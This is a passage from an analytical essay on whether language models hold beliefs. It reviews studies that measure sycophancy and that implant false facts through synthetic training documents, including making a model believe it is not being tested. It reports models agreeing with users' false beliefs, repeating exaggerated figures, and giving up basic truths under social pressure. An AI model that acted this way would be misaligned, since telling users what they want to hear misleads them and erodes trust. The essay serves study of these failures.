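(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86.

If the model's confidence falls to 0.3 instead, its odds drop from 9:1 to 3:7, a factor of 21, while the user's denial justifies a factor of only 1.5. Justifying a drop that large would take seven or eight such users judging independently, and one user repeating her denial eight times would not be enough.

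Researchers rarely know how often users deny true claims, so they can't do this calculation for real conversations. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the effect of a user's opinion with the effect of someone else's. The researchers asked models how likely outcomes were, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a certain country would find some behaviour acceptable. Each question included a relevant piece of information. In one version nobody gave an opinion, in the second a named third person predicted the outcome, and in the third the user did. If the user's prediction changes the model's answer more than the third person's does, the extra change is hard to explain as a response to evidence.

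The table gives the effects in log-odds. The last column shows what a 50% estimate would become after adding the user's extra effect, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Extra effect if the opinion is the user's | 50% would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 59% |
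| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 52% |

Attributing the opinion to the user had a statistically significant extra effect for every model. GPT-4o-mini shifted its answers mainly because someone held the opinion, and only slightly more when that person was the user. The smallest Llama model's answers didn't shift for a third person's opinion but shifted a lot for the user's, though the user's extra effect was only 0.35 when the researchers asked each question five times and allowed some randomness in the answers.

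This comparison can't show whether either shift was the right size. A model that gave everyone's opinion too much weight would show no extra effect for users. A user might also know more about a negotiation she describes than a stranger whose name the researchers picked from a list.

Atwell and colleagues therefore also test whether a model's probabilities fit together. They ask the model for the probability of the outcome, and for the probability of the extra information if the outcome happened and if it didn't. Bayes' rule then gives the estimate the model should reach. Even before anyone gave an opinion, the models' root-mean-square error against this estimate was between 0.20 and 0.45. The user's opinion increased the error when a model's estimate was too high and reduced it when the estimate was too low. The increase is unsurprising, because the researchers looked only at cases in which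 the opinion had pushed the estimate up further. Their Bayesian estimate also ignores the opinion, so a model that rightly gave some weight to a well-informed user could seem less rational.

In one attempt to train sycophancy away, they trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent answers. The user's extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the third person's effect rose from about zero to 0.66, so the model still moved a long way towards other people's opinions.

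### Conversations and tasks

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far a reply follows what the user seems to think, using 18 models that included the flagship models of August 2026. They chose 349 propositions, such as that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious and depressed by more than a certain amount. For each one they generated 32 prompts from users who seemed to believe it to different degrees. Other language models then judged how confident the user and the reply each sounded. For each proposition, the researchers fitted

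log-odds of the reply's confidence = α + β × log-odds of the user's confidence.

The score is the average of β, multiplied by 100. A score of zero means the user's attitude makes no difference. The researchers calculated separate scores for conversations and for prompts that gave the model a task, such as writing a report. They counted tasks only when it seemed important for the user to have the facts right.

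| Model | Score in conversation | Score on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model's replies would otherwise sound 50% confident. With a score of 28, its replies to a user who seemed 20% sure would sound about 40% confident, and its replies to one who seemed 80% sure would sound about 60% confident. With a score of 70, those figures would be about 27% and 73%.

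A model can get a positive score without going beyond the evidence. Users like the one in the worked example are 1.5 times as likely to affirm a claim if it is true as if it is false, and 1.5 times as likely to deny it if it is false as if it is true. Changing a user's denial to an affirmation should therefore raise the model's log-odds by 2 × ln 1.5, or about 0.81. If users who deny the claim sound 20% sure it is true and users who affirm it sound 80% sure, their log-odds differ by about 2.77. The ideal score would then be 100 × 0.81 / 2.77, or about 29, almost exactly GLM-5.2's score in conversation.

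But Botas and colleagues chose propositions on which users were unlikely to know anything the models didn't, and filtered out prompts that contained new evidence. So the opinions in their prompts were probably worth much less than this. The value of an opinion also can't easily explain why every model scored higher on tasks. A doctor's assumption that a patient is in no danger is equally good evidence whether she is asking a question or requesting a discharge report.

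The higher scores on tasks suggest acceptance. A model may treat the user's assumption as true in order to write what she asked for, without changing whatever beliefs it may have. It could still point out the problem while doing the task. For example, when a user asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a corrected one.

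The ranking of the models is more reliable than their scores. Two models wrote the prompts, and in conversation every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on one writer's prompts than on the other's. The test also covers only single replies in English. As the researchers point out, a model that never changed its answer for any reason would score very well.

### Persuaded or only agreeing

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models give way to please the user. They took multiple-choice questions that GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 had answered correctly, and added a claim that supported a wrong answer. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and the more accurate the source had supposedly been, the more often they followed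 it. An unsupported claim had somewhat more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, as Atwell's group had found.

In another version, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's claim had about the same effect in both cases. If the models had kept their beliefs and were only telling the user what she wanted to hear, her claim should have had less effect when she wouldn't see the answer. The result suggests instead that they gave her claim too much weight.

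It isn't decisive, however, because a habit of agreeing that began as a way of winning approval might continue when nobody is there to approve. The researchers also told the models in both conditions that only correct answers would score, which may have weakened any tendency to please.

Evidence from models' internal activity supports the explanation that they keep their beliefs but say otherwise. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) identifies the attention heads whose activity differs most between true and false statements. In 12 models with public weights, an average of about two thirds of these heads were also among those that best distinguished users with false beliefs from users with true ones. Pandey concludes that the models register the user's mistake and agree anyway. This internal signal also seems to persist after training that reduces sycophancy. Llama 3.1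 70B agreed with users' false beliefs 39% of the time and its successor only 3.5%, but the heads overlapped almost as much in the successor.

One of the experiments makes it less clear that this signal is a belief. When Pandey switched off the shared heads in a small model, Gemma-2-2B, it agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time instead of 28%, but it judged facts as accurately as before (70%, compared with 69%). The heads apparently help the model resist agreeing with users' false beliefs, but its own beliefs about the facts don't seem to depend on them. The signal may instead indicate that someone is wrong.

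In *Belief Without Justification*, Noël (2026) traces sycophancy to a different component. In ten of eleven small models, it depended mainly on the strongest pattern in a single table of the model's weights. Weakening that pattern reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points. Strengthening it raised the rate of sycophancy on neutral prompts by 18 points, which is good evidence that the pattern is a cause of sycophancy. The exception was Mistral-7B-v0.3, where sycophancy was spread more widely and the same edit failed, as Noël had predicted from the model's weights.

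Noël's description of a sycophantic model is close to Pandey's. Such a model can state a fact correctly when asked neutrally and then retract it as soon as a user disagrees. But the user's opinion may actually have changed the model's belief for the rest of the conversation. To find out, researchers could wait until the model retracts the fact, then set it a problem whose solution depends on that fact, without mentioning the disagreement.

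### Pressure without evidence

People keep some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models do the same. They used five well-established propositions: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

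In each conversation, the model first rejected a false claim. The researchers then appealed to its relationship with the user, raised general doubts about whether a model can know anything, or used its own concessions and style of argument against it. They gave no evidence about the Earth, the Moon or arithmetic. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement.

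All the October models gave way under social pressure alone, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the February models resisted social pressure and challenged the user's premises, but the researchers eventually got each of them to give way too, usually with sceptical arguments.

Updating on testimony can't explain this. If a model is 99.9999% sure that 2 + 2 = 4, a denial from the user in the worked example should leave it more than 99.999% sure. The sceptical arguments are a little different, because doubts about a source can be a reason to trust it less. But the user only asserted that the training data might be unreliable, which is no more reason to doubt arithmetic than to doubt anything else.

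The experiment doesn't show how often models give way, because Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a single failure as a failure overall. They also don't report how many models endorsed the falsehood and how many only suspended judgement. They tested one proposition per subject, only in English, and didn't compare these propositions with less central ones. They didn't put people through the same conversations, so the study can't show that people would do better. They say in one place that every conversation lasted 20 turns, and in another that conversations stopped at the first failure.

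Sokol and colleagues conclude only that these five commitments weren't core beliefs under the conditions they tested. They also accept that a model might have been accommodating the user or reasoning from a supposition without saying so. A philosophy student may similarly concede in a seminar that she can't know she has hands, and still act as if she has them. In one conversation GPT-4o described in detail how a flat Earth would look, but a novelist could do that without believing the Earth is flat. If a model that had "accepted" a flat Earth still planned a flight over the North Pole, that would suggest its belief hadn't changed.

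### Beliefs instilled by training

Training can change what a model states in every later conversation. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models believe false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (the normal temperature is 350°F). They compared a persuasive prompt, direct edits to the model's weights, and further training on about 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true.

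Researchers used three tests to measure how deeply a model believed a fact. They checked whether it used the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. They also challenged the fact, and they looked inside the model to see whether it represented the fact like things it already took to be true.

Direct edits did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact in other tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. Models trained on the documents usually did well on all three tests. They mostly kept the false belief even when the researchers told them they had just been trained on something false, or when another model argued against it for four turns. Giving one model more time to reason made little difference.

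Plausibility mattered a great deal. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Probes trained to detect the implanted falsehoods picked out most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that detection doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved a falsehood, since invented documents may leave other traces.

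Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as something it knew. After training on 10,000 facts, the model used new ones without mentioning their source in 86% of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. When challenged, it abandoned the facts more easily than models trained on documents about one fact. The researchers then rewarded it for using facts without citing the prompt. This made it act more as if it believed the facts, but they warn that it also made their test harder to trust, because the model had been rewarded for passing a very similar one.

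Sutradhar and Roger say a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as if it does. But such behavior is weaker evidence of belief when the model has been made to behave that way, just as sounding convinced is weaker evidence when an actor is paid to do it. They therefore also looked for words like "false" and "wrong" in the model's internal states. These words rarely appeared when the model used a false fact from the marked part of its prompt.

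### A model's reason or only a cause

Developers instil beliefs for their own purposes. For example, they may want a model to believe that nobody is testing it so that they can see how it behaves. That purpose explains why the model states the belief, but it doesn't seem to be the model's own reason. A model trained on the cake documents defends 450°F with details from those documents, much as someone who had read a convincing but false cookbook would. If the model has a reason for its claim, that reason is what the documents reported.

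A training reward can also cause a model's answer without being the model's reason for giving it. Sokol and colleagues cite Mrinank Sharma and others, who found widespread sycophancy in models trained on human ratings, probably because the raters preferred agreeable answers. High ratings changed the models' weights, but a model needn't represent ratings when it answers the parent. Similarly, people like sugar because it helped their ancestors survive, but they don't eat cake for that reason.

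Approval could still be a model's reason if its answers depended on the prospect of getting it. The experiment with the private grader resembles Kelly's test in removing the benefit of agreeing. The models kept following the user's claim when she couldn't see the answer, so their answers apparently didn't depend on pleasing her. Even McCormick, who thinks people can treat something as a reason without realising it, would need some sign that approval affects the answers.

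If a model gave the right answer in private and the wrong one to a user it expected the right answer to annoy, the case for a practical reason would be stronger, but it would be a reason for what the model said, and its belief might not have changed.

### Whether approval-seeking masks a capacity

If the model whose confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.3 has a belief, that belief is badly supported and clearly violates the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence. If the model has no belief, its statement still misrepresents the evidence to the parent.

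The constitutive claim requires only a capacity to respond to evidence, so a sycophantic model might still have beliefs if approval-seeking masks that capacity. Pandey's results give this some support, because the signal that a user is wrong remains even when the model agrees with her. If approval-seeking is a mask, it should also be removable, and models did agree with users less often when Noël weakened one pattern in the weights.

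However, Shapira and colleagues found that models that resisted users also tended to resist good sources. The table gives the percentage of cases in which two models adopted a suggested answer. The suggestion was right in half the questions.

| Model | Suggestion from the user | Suggestion from a more credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less likely to follow credible sources. When the researchers removed a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models became worse at accepting corrections from reliable sources, although they kept most of their other abilities. These results suggest that sycophancy is largely the same process as updating on evidence, with too much weight on what the user says. If approval-seeking only hid a separate ability to follow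 evidence, removing it should have left that ability intact.

That is still compatible with the capacity claim, at least as Helton understands it, because the models followed accurate sources more often than inaccurate ones and so responded to differences in evidence. But Flores requires a believer to respond rationally whenever conditions are good and nothing interferes. If giving users too much weight is simply how a model handles information, nothing is interfering, and by her standard the resulting states may not be beliefs.

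Implanted facts raise the opposite problem. Slocum and colleagues treat resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief, while Flores and Helton think that a state that evidence couldn't change isn't a belief. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450°F may be right to discount a single opponent in a debate. A better test would be to give the model strong new evidence, such as a series of burnt cakes, and check whether its confidence falls by a reasonable amount.

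### Whose fault an unsupported statement is

Clifford blamed the shipowner for how he formed his belief. A model doesn't choose its training, and nobody has shown that it makes sense to blame a model. But as with Flores's bees, we can say that a model handled evidence badly and still not blame it.

Developers choose what to train for and can test the result, and they seem to accept that sycophancy is a defect. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. Anthropic describes testing its 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns, and later training Opus 4.7 on artificial examples of users pushing back. A developer that knew its model told users what they wanted to hear, and left it that way because users liked it, would be in much the same position as the shipowner. A developer that implants a false fact for a safety test and then releases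 the model to the public is even more clearly to blame.

For tasks, Botas and colleagues propose a standard they call proactive honesty, under which a model should do what the user asks but at least mention assumptions that may be false. A model that writes the discharge report without comment fails this standard. The doctor is also at fault, since she had examined the patient and was responsible for the diagnosis.

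The hospital parent is much less to blame. She could ask neutral questions and check the answers with the surgeon, but she may not know that her own doubts affected the reply. If the model would have agreed with her whatever she said, its agreement may feel like a second opinion, but it gives her no reason to be more confident that she is right.
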